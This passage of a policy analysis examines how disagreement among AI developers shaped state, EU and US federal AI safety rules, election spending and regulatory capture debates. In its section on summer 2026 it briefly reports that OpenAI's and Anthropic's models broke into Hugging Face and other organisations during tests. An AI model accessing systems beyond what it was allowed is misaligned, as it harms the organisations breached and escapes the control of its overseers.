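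Agreement between the two leading specialist AI developers probably made SB 315 easier to pass, but the law also required fairly little of them. The annual audits mainly check whether a company makes the required disclosures and follows its own safety guidelines, so a company with weak guidelines could pass.

OpenAI's support also fits a wider strategy it calls "reverse federalism", in which states adopt compatible laws that later become the basis for a national standard. Stan notes that OpenAI's president meanwhile helps fund a super PAC (a political committee with no limit on its election spending) that wants federal law to override state rules. The company may sincerely prefer the Illinois law to no law, but it can also cite that law to argue against stricter ones, as it soon did in Massachusetts.

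### Massachusetts and the four-month evaluations

The Massachusetts Senate passed an economic development bill on 23 July 2026 that included much stronger AI rules. One amendment would require large developers to undergo independent tests for remaining catastrophic risks every four months, as well as audits of whether they obey the law. The attorney general could sue companies that broke the rules, according to the Massachusetts Senate's *Senate Passes Economic Development Bill Investing in Housing, Research, and Responsible AI* (2026).

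Unlike the Illinois auditors, the evaluators would judge a model's dangers themselves instead of relying on the developer's guidelines. They would consider whether the model could contribute to a disaster that killed or seriously injured at least 50 people or caused $1 billion in property damage. Ryan (2026) explains in *OpenAI Warns of Confusion as Massachusetts Readies Crackdown* that their findings would be public, but the state could not use them to stop AI development.

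Anthropic called the Massachusetts proposal "the clearest and strongest AI legislation in the country". Google and OpenAI opposed it, according to The Information's *Anthropic Splits From Google, OpenAI Over State AI Safety Bill*. OpenAI wanted Massachusetts to copy Illinois. Donnie Fowler, who runs OpenAI's state policy work, compared an Illinois audit to a yearly car inspection and the Massachusetts evaluations to taking the engine apart and putting it back together every few months.

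OpenAI also warned that the evaluations would slow the release of cybersecurity models that could protect people from the risks legislators feared. This is possible, but Ryan describes nothing in the proposal that would let the state block a release. Any delay would have to come from the work of doing the evaluations, or from a company's reluctance to release a model before seeing the results.

Developers replace their models so quickly that an annual check could miss several, which is a good argument for frequent evaluations. But evaluators with enough expertise may be hard to find, and the public could learn less from three hurried evaluations a year than from one thorough one.

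Anthropic would have to comply with the same rule as its rivals, but it had already said that it would accept outside evaluators whatever other companies did. If it was going to pay for much of this work anyway, the law would add more to its competitors' costs than to its own, which makes its willingness to comply weaker evidence that its support was sincere. In the two-firm model, this difference in added costs does not by itself guarantee that Anthropic would gain, and nobody has published the figures needed to tell whether it would.

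Brian Peters, Anthropic's head of government affairs for North America, defended the proposal at an Axios event that the company sponsored. Moberg (2026), in *Massachusetts lawmaker says AI growth and guardrails can coexist*, quotes him as saying that AI companies "should not be grading their own homework" and that government needs the power to act on what evaluators find. Granting that power would go further than the Senate's text. If Anthropic keeps pushing for it during negotiations, its support will look less like an attempt to get credit for a rule with limited consequences.

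At the same event the bill's main author, Senator Barry Finegold, justified it partly by citing leading AI companies' public calls for more unified safeguards. This is some evidence that politicians use corporate support in the way the business conflict account predicts. Finegold also said he would rather leave AI to the federal government, but that states had to act because it was doing nothing.

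The state's wish to attract AI companies works against the proposal. Governor Maura Healey left the safeguards out of her own economic development plan while trying to build up the local AI industry. The Senate's bill itself offers $75 million to support the development and use of AI. These are ordinary signs of structural power, which remains despite Anthropic's support because the state could still lose investment from other companies.

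The Senate's version could become law only if the House and the governor agreed to it. In September the bill, S.3228, went to a conference committee, where members of both chambers negotiate a common text, according to Boston 25 News' *Mass. ‘Future Booth’ gives residents a direct line to lawmakers*. In earlier years this would have been too late, but new rules let legislators hold formal votes on conference bills after July, according to Healy (2026) in *July 31 isn't the hard deadline anymore*. They have until the session ends in early January 2027.

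Tam does not include Massachusetts among the states with new frontier AI obligations in late 2026. If the evaluations survive, Massachusetts will provide the best American evidence that a split among leading developers can produce a stricter rule. Federal law could still override that rule, although a bill that members of Congress were revising in November would displace only weaker state laws, according to *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026). If legislators replace the evaluations with an Illinois-style audit, OpenAI and Google will have got most of what they wanted despite losing Anthropic's support.

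### Voluntary assessments in California

OpenAI and Anthropic were on the same side again in California in September 2026, when Newsom signed two bills on outside assessment. According to CIO Dive, SB 813 sets up a framework for independent organisations to assess AI systems, and AB 1405 creates a state register of auditors with standards for their independence and integrity. Neither law requires a frontier developer to undergo the kind of evaluation proposed in Massachusetts.

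When Senator Jerry McNerney introduced SB 813 in 2025, it offered developers legal protection if a private organisation certified their models. That made it partly a liability bill, like SB 3444 in Illinois. Later versions dropped the protection. The June 2026 text proposed a state commission to write two sets of standards, one for obeying existing law and a more demanding one for companies that wanted to show they did more than the law required. Under that text, failing to meet a standard would not by itself make a company liable.

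The Senate had passed an earlier version by 31 votes to 7. Safety groups supported the June text, while several technology trade associations opposed it, according to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 813* (2026). As with Waxman-Markey, individual companies and trade associations took different positions.

Accounts differ on what the signed version contains. Gizmodo's *Newsom Signs AI Industry-Approved AI Regulation Bills Into Law in California* describes the commission. *Newsom Signs McNerney’s Landmark Bill to Assess Artificial Intelligence Safety Risks*, from Sen. Jerry McNerney's office, does not mention it and instead describes a framework under the state's Government Operations Agency. Both describe the scheme as voluntary. The framework takes effect on 1 January 2027.

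OpenAI announced its support only hours before Newsom signed the bills, too late to help them pass the legislature. Anthropic had endorsed them in August. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, had asked for much more in a June essay, calling for mandatory outside testing of powerful models for cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of human control, and automated AI research that could make the other three dangers worse. Under his proposal, the government could block or reverse the release of models that failed. In 2024 Anthropic had been more cautious, saying that some form of outside testing would probably become a legal requirement but that it was not yet clear what the tests should be.

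SB 813 is so far from what Amodei asked for that Anthropic's endorsement is weak evidence of how much regulation the company would accept, and OpenAI's endorsement is even weaker evidence. The split between the companies did not matter here because they agreed on these bills, and both could easily accept a voluntary scheme.

The laws may still help later regulation by increasing administrative capacity. A government that wants to require outside evaluations needs qualified evaluators and some way to recognise bad ones. The register and the assessment standards could provide both.

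### Europe's fight over general-purpose models

The European Commission's 2021 proposal for the AI Act regulated AI mainly according to how people used it. A system for choosing job applicants would face strict rules, but a general-purpose model that could do thousands of tasks did not fit easily into any category. After ChatGPT appeared, the European Parliament proposed requiring companies that developed such models to reduce risks to fundamental rights, check training data for bias and limit the models' environmental impact.

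Large American developers publicly supported AI regulation but privately lobbied against these duties, according to Social Europe's *Big Tech lobbying is derailing the AI Act*. Its author, Bram Vranken, works for a group that campaigns against corporate lobbying. He reports that 86% of senior Commission officials' meetings on AI in 2023 were with industry. Another opinion piece, Transformer's *The “ethics vs safety” fight misses the real enemy*, says that OpenAI lobbied to weaken the act and that Meta sent policymakers a 134-page document suggesting how to rewrite it.

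The hardest opposition to overcome came from two much smaller European developers, Mistral in France and Aleph Alpha in Germany. Mistral had hired Cédric O, a former French minister for digital affairs with access to President Emmanuel Macron. He helped organise the 2023 letter in which executives of European companies warned about the act. He argued that rules on the models themselves would prevent Europe from developing competitors to the American companies.

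In November 2023 France, Germany and Italy proposed replacing binding duties on general-purpose models in the draft EU AI Act with codes of conduct that would at first carry no penalties. Blocking a law in the Council, where national governments vote, takes at least four countries with more than 35% of the EU's population. These three had about 47%, so they needed only one more country. Mistral, a French AI developer, had little money compared with Google, but it had persuaded the French government, which could put the whole act at risk.

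Some businesses opposed exempting the models. The European DIGITAL SME Alliance, which represents small technology companies, argued that an exemption would leave its members with the burden of making products built on the models safe. The issue divided the supply chain, as genetically modified food had divided supermarkets and biotechnology companies, but small software companies had much less political influence than the supermarkets.

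Negotiators reached a compromise in December 2023. Developers of most general-purpose models have to provide technical documentation and respect copyright, though open-weight developers are exempt from some of the documentation. Developers of models that pose a "systemic risk" must also test them for safety, report incidents and keep them secure against cyberattacks. The act presumes that a model poses such a risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations. The Commission thought at the time that GPT-4 and probably Google's Gemini exceeded this threshold.

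The compromise therefore placed the heaviest duties on American companies and initially spared the European ones that had fought hardest. Binding rules survived, partly because Parliament insisted on them, so the case is further evidence that governments can regulate without a leading firm's help. But division among developers can also work against governments, which the business conflict account can miss. Here it gave opponents of the rules a more sympathetic representative, because a French minister could defend a promising local company much more easily than Google.

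The argument about European independence looked weaker in February 2024, when Microsoft announced a partnership with Mistral that included a €15 million investment. The deal gave an American company that had opposed strict rules on these models a stake in the firm that had made the European case against them. The sum was small for both companies, and the investment doesn't prove that Mistral had lobbied on Microsoft's behalf.

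### Who signed the Code of Practice

The AI Act left many details to a voluntary Code of Practice, which independent experts wrote after consulting companies, researchers and campaigners. The code has three chapters, on transparency, copyright, and safety and security. The safety and security chapter applies only to models with systemic risk, whose developers have to assess them for loss of human control, cyberattacks, harmful manipulation, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Early drafts also required developers to assess the risk of large-scale discrimination, but the experts made this optional in March 2025.

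The Commission published the final code on 10 July 2025. By the beginning of August, about two dozen companies had signed all of it, including Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Microsoft, Amazon and Mistral. Google signed despite warning that the act and the code could slow AI development in Europe. xAI signed only the safety and security chapter and complained that other parts, especially the copyright chapter, would harm innovation. Meta refused to sign, saying the code created legal uncertainty and went beyond what the act required.

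Mistral's decision to sign the code looks like strategic support rather than enthusiasm. A week before the Commission published the code, Mistral's chief executive had joined other European business leaders in asking for a two-year delay to important parts of the act. The company then quickly said that it would sign. The duties for general-purpose models were about to take effect on 2 August 2025, and signing gave companies a simpler way to show that they complied.

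The companies' disagreement came too late to affect whether Europe would regulate general-purpose models, but it may have affected how easily the code gained acceptance. Meta's claim that the code was unworkable was harder to believe after so many of its competitors had signed, although signing a voluntary code does not prove that a company can or will follow it. Dividing the code into chapters also limited the damage from the copyright dispute, because xAI could reject the copyright chapter and still commit to the safety rules.

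Meta still has to obey the act, which gave the Commission power to enforce these duties from August 2026. But Meta can't use the code to show that it complies.

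## Why has disagreement among AI developers not produced a US federal safety law?

The United States still had no general federal law on AI safety in early December 2026. Much of the disagreement among developers in Washington is about whether a federal law should replace the safety laws that states have already passed. That question divides people who all say they want federal rules. Most bills also need 60 votes in the Senate and the signature of a president who favours light regulation, neither of which developers control.

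### From a moratorium to a federal floor

In 2025 supporters of preemption, in which federal law displaces state laws on the same matter, tried to get it without offering any federal safety rules. They put a ten-year moratorium on state AI laws into a budget bill, and on 1 July the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove it, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026). The moratorium needed only a simple majority because it was part of a budget bill, and President Trump's party controlled the Senate. Opposition was probably weaker than the vote suggests, since senators who could see that the moratorium would lose had little reason to support it publicly.

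Trump then used his executive powers, ordering the attorney general in December 2025 to set up a task force solely to challenge state AI laws and cutting off states with "onerous" AI laws from some federal broadband money. Alan Butler, who runs the Electronic Privacy Information Center, a civil liberties group, argues that neither a president nor an agency can cancel a state law. Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026) lists the administration's attempts and notes that none of them is a statute.

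Pressure from Washington may still have had some effect. xAI and the Justice Department both sued over Colorado's 2024 AI law, and the state replaced it with a milder one in May 2026, before any court had ruled.

| Date | Proposal or action | Effect on state laws | Position in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| July 2025 | Moratorium in the budget bill | Ten-year freeze | Removed by the Senate, 99–1 |
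| December 2025 | Executive order | Lawsuits and loss of some federal money | Not a statute |
| March 2026 | White House framework | One "minimally burdensome national standard" | Not a statute |
| June 2026 | House discussion draft | Three-year freeze | Not enacted |
| July 2026 | Federal Trade Commission's proposed policy statement | Laws like Colorado's give way where they conflict with federal regulation | Not a statute |
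| July 2026 | FRONTIER Act in the House | No new state duties on developers in three areas | Under revision |
| September 2026 | Senate draft | Federal law overrides state AI laws | Not enacted |

Unlike the moratorium, the 2026 proposals in Congress combine preemption with duties on developers. Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, wrote the June draft. It pleased neither side of the debate about states' powers, and Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) quotes a safety group's complaint that it did too little about the dangers of advanced AI. Broadband Breakfast reports that a group of 203 state legislators from 42 states wrote to oppose the freeze.

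In July Obernolte and Trahan introduced the FRONTIER Act, which covers only developers that train models with more than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations. It would require risk-management frameworks, independent audits and reports of serious safety incidents, according to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026). States could not add new duties on developers for risk transparency, outside audits or incident reports, but they could still protect children and regulate businesses that use AI.

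Senators were discussing a stronger proposal. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) describes a draft that would give AI companies a duty of care and let the federal government block unsafe models. The draft would combine the strictest federal powers on offer with broad preemption of state AI laws.

On 19 November, after Democrats won control of both chambers for the next Congress, Trahan published an outline of a revised FRONTIER Act. It proposes what she calls "floor preemption", under which federal law would override weaker state laws and leave more protective ones in force.

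### Why it matters which level of government decides

If Congress fails to pass an AI law, state laws still apply, whereas companies faced no international limits when governments failed to agree on a climate treaty. A developer that asks for a federal AI law may therefore want either more or less regulation than the states provide. We can infer very little from its request without knowing what would happen to the state laws.

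A new federal law could leave developers with fewer obligations, for example by replacing Illinois's compulsory audits with a duty to publish a safety plan. A company that opposed such a law could want stricter regulation. This complicates the argument that a divided industry is easier to regulate, because that argument treats the adoption of a rule as a success for the government.

Disagreement over which level of government should set the rules can also block a federal law that everyone claims to want. Suppose the Senate has three choices: leave AI to the states, pass a mild law that replaces state laws, or pass a strict law that lets states go further. Forty-five senators want the mild law and another 45 want the strict one, but both groups would rather leave AI to the states than accept the other group's choice. The last ten would vote for either. All 100 senators want a federal law,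 but each version gets only 55 votes, five short of the 60 it needs.

If developers split the same way as the senators in this example, their disagreement does not help break the deadlock. Each version of the law has a corporate supporter, so each group of senators can say that industry considers its version workable. By contrast, when DuPont changed its position on CFCs, it weakened the case for no international limits.

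Matt Schruers, head of the Computer and Communications Industry Association (CCIA), argues for one set of rules because states may define AI products differently and conflicting requirements burden small businesses most. CCIA's chief economist estimates that preempting state laws would save the federal government about $600 billion through 2035. About $561 billion of this is extra tax revenue that he expects from faster adoption of AI. The estimate depends on the association's own assumptions.

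CCIA also counted 131 state AI laws enacted in 2025, but only a few states have passed frontier safety laws like California's, and the FRONTIER Act would leave many other kinds of state AI law in place. The combined cost of state AI laws is therefore a poor argument for preempting frontier safety laws in particular.

Doug Fiefia, the Republican who sponsored Utah's failed safety bill, answered Schruers at a panel in Washington on 1 December. He objected to a three-year freeze, saying that "three years is a lifetime in AI" (Keith, 2026, *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation*). Fiefia would have the federal government handle catastrophic risks that cross state lines, and the states handle fraud, deepfakes and children's safety. The FRONTIER Act divides responsibility in a similar way, which suggests that the two sides could agree on catastrophic risks if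 the federal rules were strict enough.

Butler suggested that Congress copy the strongest state protections, which would give states less reason to pass their own laws. Trahan's floor would move in that direction, but somebody would have to decide which state laws are more protective than the federal one. A state law might require incident reports within three days but no audits, while the federal law required audits but allowed 15 days for reports. Courts could compare the laws as a whole or one duty at a time, and developers would have good reason to sue over the answer.

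### What the election money bought

The same dispute over preemption shaped AI companies' and investors' spending on the November 2026 elections. Leading the Future, a group of super PACs formed in August 2025 to support industry-friendly politicians in both parties (Fortune, 2025), wants one national rulebook that overrides state laws. Its rival, Public First, opposes preemption unless Congress adopts a strong federal standard, according to Axios' *Anthropic pours $20 million into AI policy fight* (2026).

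| | Leading the Future | Public First |
|---|---|---|
| Main known donors | Andreessen Horowitz and its founders, $50 million; Greg and Anna Brockman, $25 million | Anthropic, $40 million (not for elections); Dario Amodei, $1 million |
| Fundraising claimed by the group | Over $140 million by April 2026 | Over $80 million by June 2026 |
| Reported election spending | At least $54 million | Over $63 million, by its own count |
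| Congressional candidates elected | 41 of 48, with two races undecided when reported | 10 of 17 |

Leading the Future said it had raised $125 million by the end of 2025, according to an article published by Rep. Ted Lieu's office, but its *Report of Receipts and Disbursements* (2026) records $50.3 million for the same period. Half of the recorded money came from the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and his wife Anna gave $12.5 million each. The group reported another $25 million from Andreessen Horowitz in early 2026.

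Those donations add up to $75.1 million, the same total that Citation Needed's online tracker, *Leading the Future*, still showed for the main committee in November. The committee therefore seems to have received no large donation after February. The group's own totals may have included pledges and money for its nonprofit arm, which does not have to name its donors.

OpenAI itself gave to neither side. In February its head of global affairs, Chris Lehane, told staff that the company would not fund super PACs or political nonprofits because it wanted to keep control of its political spending. Gold also reports in *Why OpenAI says it isn’t spending on Super PACs* that employees remained free to donate. Brockman's donation was therefore personal, but that distinction would probably have done little to reassure a legislator who feared Leading the Future's advertisements.

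Anthropic itself donated $20 million to Public First's nonprofit parent in February and another $20 million in July. Anthropic (2026) says neither donation may be used to influence an election. This restriction has limited effect, because money for public education can free other donors' money for campaigning.

The largest fight was over Alex Bores, a co-author of New York's RAISE Act, who ran in a Democratic primary for Congress in June. Estimates of what the two networks spent for and against him range from about $21 million to $27 million. Leading the Future helped to defeat Bores, but the winner, Micah Lasher, was also a critic of the industry and campaigned on AI safety. Fortune (2026) quotes him as saying to the AI companies, "I won’t be taking my cues from either of you".

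The primary also hurt Leading the Future's fundraising. Brockman withdrew from a plan to give another $25 million after strong protests from OpenAI employees, according to NDTV Profit's *AI Safety Advocates Make Gains After $110 Million Midterm Fight*. The New York Times had reported the withdrawal in September. Axios' *AI safeguards group Public First Action says it has raised $80 million* (2026) reports that Public First Action, the nonprofit parent, said it had raised $20 million in ten days around the time of the primary, and that its organisers credited a backlash against the other side's spending. Divisions inside a company can matter too, although studies of business conflict usually treat each company as having one position. OpenAI's employees seem to have changed what its president did with his own money.

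Both networks had become cautious by the general election. Sledge (2026), in *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms*, calculated in late October that only 5% of their direct spending had gone to contested general election races. Leading the Future then made one large bet, on Darline Graham, a Republican senator in South Carolina, which Trump had won by 18 points in 2024. According to Stan (2026), in *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina*, two super PACs linked to the group spent $4.8 million on her, and she lost to a Democrat who called her "Data Center Darline".

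Leading the Future's candidates won 85% of the time, compared with 59% for Public First's. These rates are weak evidence of the groups' influence, because Leading the Future backed many politicians in safe seats who would have won anyway. Its money also did not reliably buy agreement. It spent over $2 million supporting Byron Donalds for governor of Florida, but he endorsed state AI rules that its donors oppose. Ben McAdams of Utah, another major beneficiary, called for federal guardrails.

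The winners include Scott Wiener, who wrote California's SB 53, and Manny Rutinel, an architect of Colorado's AI law. Public First helped both. A few members with detailed knowledge of AI could influence a technical bill more than dozens with no record on the subject, though they will have little seniority as new members.

### The summer attacks and what developers said next

After OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face in July 2026, Anthropic disclosed that its own models had breached three organisations during badly configured tests, the Anadolu Agency reported that month. Both leading specialist developers had therefore lost control of models in tests, including Anthropic, which had campaigned hardest for regulation.

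OpenAI called for mandatory national safety rules on 9 September. Some critics thought this insincere. Reuters' *OpenAI president seeks AI safeguards as group he funds opposes curbs* (2026) reports that Leading the Future, which OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, had helped to fund, opposes rules that "unduly constrain or delay AI development". But the group also says it wants a national framework. Someone who wanted moderate federal rules and no state rules could support both OpenAI's request and Leading the Future. The two positions would conflict openly only over a federal law that was strict or left the states free to go further.

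Three days later Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, published the essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*. He proposed placing outside evaluators inside AI companies, coordinating the pace of development across the industry, and seeking global cooperation. Anthropic committed to the first step alone. ANI, an Indian news agency, reported that Sam Altman of OpenAI agreed about the pace and promised to match Anthropic's commitment on evaluators.

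Mark Zuckerberg was less enthusiastic, suggesting that the industry did not need to slow down together and pointing out that Meta had delayed one of its own models over safety and security concerns, according to ETV Bharat. That example supports leaving decisions to companies, but it is only one delay by one company, and Amodei's argument concerned what companies do when their competitors will not wait.

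Altman's agreement is easier to interpret for some of Amodei's steps than for others. A company can let evaluators in without falling far behind its rivals. Slowing down alone would set it back far more, and competition law may make companies wary of agreeing to slow down together. Support for a binding law that set the pace of development would therefore be much stronger evidence that their positions are converging than an exchange of promises would be.

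On 29 September, Trump and executives from Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed a voluntary accord at the White House. Reuters reported that the companies agreed to work with "independent auditors" and to ensure that their AI does not "hack or access technical systems in unintended ways". The Associated Press described the agreement as self-policing and reported the same day that Trump had vowed never to "stifle" AI.

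### Does agreement help a law or replace it?

The accord could make a binding law easier to pass. Both the accord and the FRONTIER Act include independent audits, and a company that has promised to work with auditors can't easily claim that audits are impossible. If it keeps the promise, it might also want a law requiring its competitors to do the same.

The White House accord could just as easily become a substitute for a federal law. Trump can say that he has dealt with the problem, and companies can ask Congress to wait and see how the promises work. Companies also remain free to change the terms or leave. California's assessment scheme is also voluntary, but the state's legislature at least wrote standards for auditors into law.

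Companies' responses to a specific bill will be better evidence of their position on federal legislation than the accord itself. The accord would look like a first step if OpenAI or Google backed a statute containing the same promises, with penalties, but like a replacement if they cited it as a reason to oppose the statute. A third possibility, which seems quite likely, is that they would accept the statute on condition that it preempts stricter state laws.

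Agreement among developers can also limit how strict a rule legislators consider reasonable. In Massachusetts, legislators who wanted a strict rule had Anthropic on their side. If all six companies supported only the accord's terms, a senator who wanted more would have no ally among them. Agreement on a mild rule may therefore make a law more likely but a strict law less likely.

It is too early to say that the summer's attacks failed to produce a law, since only about four months had passed by early December. The Montreal Protocol came two years after the announcement of the ozone hole. The attacks alarmed some voters, but the evidence from the elections was mixed. According to Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026), 56% of voters in one exit poll called AI and data centres a crucial or major factor in their vote for Congress. *How AI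 Backlash Shaped the 2026 Midterms* (Chow, 2026) emphasises anger about data centres. A politician could satisfy much of that anger with a bill on electricity prices, without addressing the testing of frontier models.

### The president, the parties and the Senate

Republicans held the presidency and both chambers of Congress throughout 2025 and 2026, so divided government can't explain why Congress failed to pass the preemption Trump wanted. The vote on the moratorium suggests that many Republican senators did not want to take power from their states without putting anything in its place. Trump's opposition helps explain why a strict law made no progress. His administration had fought even Utah's modest bill, and few Republicans in Congress had a reason to spend months on a law he might veto.

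A bill that Congress passed in the same weeks shows how much difference a president's support can make. The Bipartisan American Affordability and Jobs Act, which speeds up permits for energy projects and limits lawsuits against them, is nearly 500 pages long and amends several major environmental laws. The Senate passed it by 62 votes to 33 on 19 November, and the House by 249 to 176 on 1 December, with 46 Democrats in favour. Trump had said he would sign it, according to HPPR's *Energy permitting overhaul headed to Trump means faster reviews* (2026). So a complicated and disputed bill could still get more than 60 votes in the Senate. The comparison is imperfect, because business groups also supported faster permits, and both parties had a finished text to vote on.

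Democrats will take control of both chambers in January 2027, with at least 259 seats in the House and 56 in the Senate. They will need four Republican senators to overcome a filibuster. If Trump vetoed a bill, Congress would need two thirds of each chamber to override him. With every member voting, Democrats would need the votes of at least 11 Republican senators and up to 31 House Republicans.

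Those numbers still favour opponents, because they need to win only once. Leading the Future's spokesman hinted at this after the elections, saying that AI regulation "cannot pass without 60 votes in the Senate". His group's money may affect whether a bill stalls more than it affects who wins elections.

Congress has rivalries too. Hakeem Jeffries, who is due to become Speaker of the House, had not ruled out a special panel on AI, but some incoming committee leaders lobbied against it to protect their powers, Lau and colleagues report. Even if developers agreed on a bill, it could be delayed while committees argued over which of them should write it.

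Compared with these obstacles, corporate division seems a minor reason for the lack of a law. Developers were already divided in 2025, and agreement among them would not have changed the number of votes needed. Their positions could matter more in 2027, because supporters of a law will need a few Republican votes, and a Republican senator may find it easier to vote for a safety bill if the companies it would regulate have endorsed it. But the companies could ask for preemption in return, and the bill would then lose some Democratic votes.

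Trahan's revision of the FRONTIER Act already shows this difficulty. It would protect stricter state laws, expand incident reporting, and require disclosure and audits when developers use AI to build new models with little human involvement. Obernolte had not agreed to the changes by the end of November, and Trahan may go ahead without him. House Democrats could pass her version alone in 2027, but it would then reach the Senate, where it needs Republican votes, without its main Republican sponsor.

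## Can a government use firms' support without letting them write the rule?

A government can accept a company's help with a rule and still decide what the rule requires, provided it can check what the company tells it. Few governments can yet do this checking well for frontier AI. Competitors can supply some of the missing checks, because each has a reason to expose the others' exaggerations unless the rule would hurt them all.

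### What capture is and how to show it

In *The Theory of Economic Regulation* (1971), the classic account of regulatory capture, the economist George Stigler argued that industries usually acquire regulation and have it designed for their own benefit. A government can keep new competitors out of a market, and companies offer politicians votes and money in return. One of his tests used the weight limits American states set for trucks in the early 1930s, which tended to be looser where farmers owned many trucks and tighter where trucks competed more directly with railways.

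Carpenter and Moss (2014), in *Preventing Regulatory Capture*, complain that later scholars inferred too much from who benefited from a rule. In 1992 the economist Kip Viscusi noticed that large textile firms had stopped asking for changes to a cotton dust standard once they complied with it. He presumed they now valued the standard as a barrier to newcomers. Carpenter and Moss point out that the rule could also have survived because of inertia, public support or the difficulty of changing American law.

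Their own test has three parts. First, a researcher must say what the public interest required, in terms that others can dispute. Second, the researcher must show that the industry intended to change the policy and acted on that intention. Third, the researcher must show that the industry's actions moved the policy away from the public interest and towards the industry's own. A company's support for a rule that benefits it satisfies at most the second part. The test is hard to meet, and an article in ProMarket notes that researchers still lack agreed measures of capture and unbiased auditors to apply them.

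Some famous cases fail the test. In 1927 American radio regulators refused to open more of the spectrum to broadcasting, and scholars often blamed existing stations that wanted to keep competitors out. Moss and a colleague found essentially no evidence for this. Listeners and radio manufacturers also supported the decision, as Moss and Carpenter recount in *A Focus on Evidence and Prevention*, the book's conclusion.

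They also distinguish strong capture from weak capture. Let B be a rule's benefits, K its costs and C the damage that industry influence does to it. The rule is worth having if B − K − C is at least η, the cut-off below which the government should prefer some other policy. Capture is weak if the rule still meets the cut-off, and strong if it would have met the cut-off without the damage but now falls short. With benefits of 100, costs of 60 and a cut-off of zero, damage of 25 would leave a flawed rule worth keeping, while damage of 50 would make it harmful. If an alternative policy were worth 20, the cut-off would be 20, and even damage of 25 would be too much.

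The long deadlines that producers won for HCFCs look like weak capture at most, since the ozone treaty remained well worth having. Moss and Carpenter suspect most capture is weak. They also think companies now try to weaken regulation more often than they try to use it against newcomers.

### How AI companies influence policy

Wei, Ezell and colleagues conducted 17 interviews with AI policy experts from government, universities and civil society for *How Do AI Companies “Fine-Tune” Policy?* (2024). They did not approach anyone then affiliated with a developer of general-purpose models. The table lists the channels of influence that the experts most often called important, along with donations, which they mentioned less often.

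| Channel | What it involves | Interviews |
|---|---|---|
| Agenda-setting | Steering which problems and solutions officials discuss | 15 |
| Advocacy | Lobbying, private meetings, social events | 13 |
| Academic capture | Shaping research through funding and computing power | 10 |
| Information management | Withholding information or releasing it selectively | 9 |
| Status | Officials' deference to technical experts and famous executives | 7 |
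| Media capture | Influencing press coverage | 7 |
| Donations and gifts | Campaign money, speaking invitations | 4 |

These numbers don't measure how much each channel changes policy. Most of the experts did not think that companies had captured American AI policy by early 2024, and most worried about weak rules or none. Only three interviews touched on companies using rules against competitors. One expert doubted that companies were trying to do this, since they had not yet commercialised their products successfully, but that reason looks weaker now.

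One expert called industry consensus "by far the biggest channel of influence", because governments often defer to it. If so, an open split among developers leaves officials without a consensus to defer to. But a former congressional staffer warned that a large company may want the law to require what it already does, so that it avoids new costs while its competitors have to catch up. A company that breaks with its industry may therefore replace the industry's preferred rule with its own.

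Birhane, Angius and colleagues (2026), in *Big AI's Regulatory Capture*, searched 100 news articles about the EU AI Act and three international AI summits and found 249 cases that fitted patterns of corporate capture. The most common kinds included claims that regulation stifles innovation, and violations or contentious readings of existing laws. By Carpenter and Moss's standard, these are mostly attempts at capture, because a news report that a company made an argument doesn't establish that the argument changed a law.

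### Do safety rules protect Anthropic?

In October 2025 David Sacks, a venture capitalist who was then President Trump's adviser on AI, accused Anthropic of "running a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering". He was responding to an essay in which Anthropic's Jack Clark described his fear of what AI might become. Sacks also blamed the company for a wave of state regulation that he said was damaging start-ups.

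The concern behind the charge is real, because fixed compliance costs weigh most on small companies. Vipra and Korinek had raised it in 2023 about Google and OpenAI, whose chief executives were asking for regulation. They noted that ideas from OpenAI's researchers, such as restrictions on using large amounts of computing power, would be easier for established companies to handle, whatever the intention.

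Dario Amodei replied that California's SB 53 exempted companies with annual revenue below $500 million, and that start-ups were among Anthropic's most important customers. The exemption is a good answer to the claim that the law directly burdens start-ups, but it doesn't help a company that grows past the threshold or one whose larger supplier passes on the cost of complying.

Defenders of safety laws also point out that the biggest companies have fought them. OpenAI, Google and Meta opposed SB 1047, which would be strange if the bill protected large developers as a group. But their opposition doesn't rule out that the bill gave Anthropic an advantage, since they would also object to a rule that raised their costs more than Anthropic's.

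There is almost no direct evidence on whether frontier safety laws keep companies out of the market, because the laws are so new, so the closest evidence comes from other rules. A 2021 study for the European Commission estimated that a company with no quality management system might spend €193,000 to €330,000 setting one up to sell high-risk AI systems. That would hurt a firm with ten employees, but it is under 0.1% of $500 million.

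Europe's data protection law gives a stronger warning that rules can keep companies out of a market. *GDPR and the Lost Generation of Innovative Apps* (Janssen et al., 2022) found that about a third of the apps on Google's app store left after the law took effect, and that the number of new apps fell by half. But the law applied to developers of every size, and apps are cheap to make. Training a frontier model can cost hundreds of millions of dollars or more, so the price of computers and expert staff probably keeps out far more companies than an audit would. One of Wei and colleagues' interviewees thought that talk of regulatory barriers did not apply to "billion-dollar training runs".

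The accusation fails Carpenter and Moss's test on the available evidence. Anthropic lobbied for state laws, but nobody has shown that its lobbying moved them away from the public interest. It endorsed SB 53 after most of the terms were settled, and the clearest late change, the removal of outside audits, weakened the law. This fits the experts' worry about weak rules better than it fits Sacks's theory. The accusers have interests too. Wei and colleagues question the sincerity of some corporate complaints about capture and cite Andreessen Horowitz, an investment firm that later helped fund the campaign against state AI rules.

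A future licensing system would deserve more suspicion, because it could keep newcomers out altogether.

### What officials can find out for themselves

Policymakers who know they lack expertise ask the people who have it. *Law Proofing the Future* (2026) warns that in AI this often means the dominant technology companies. Universities are only a partial alternative because, according to *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (2025), most academic computer scientists have at some point worked for large technology companies or received money from them. Officials should ask scientists about past industry funding, though it doesn't make their evidence wrong.

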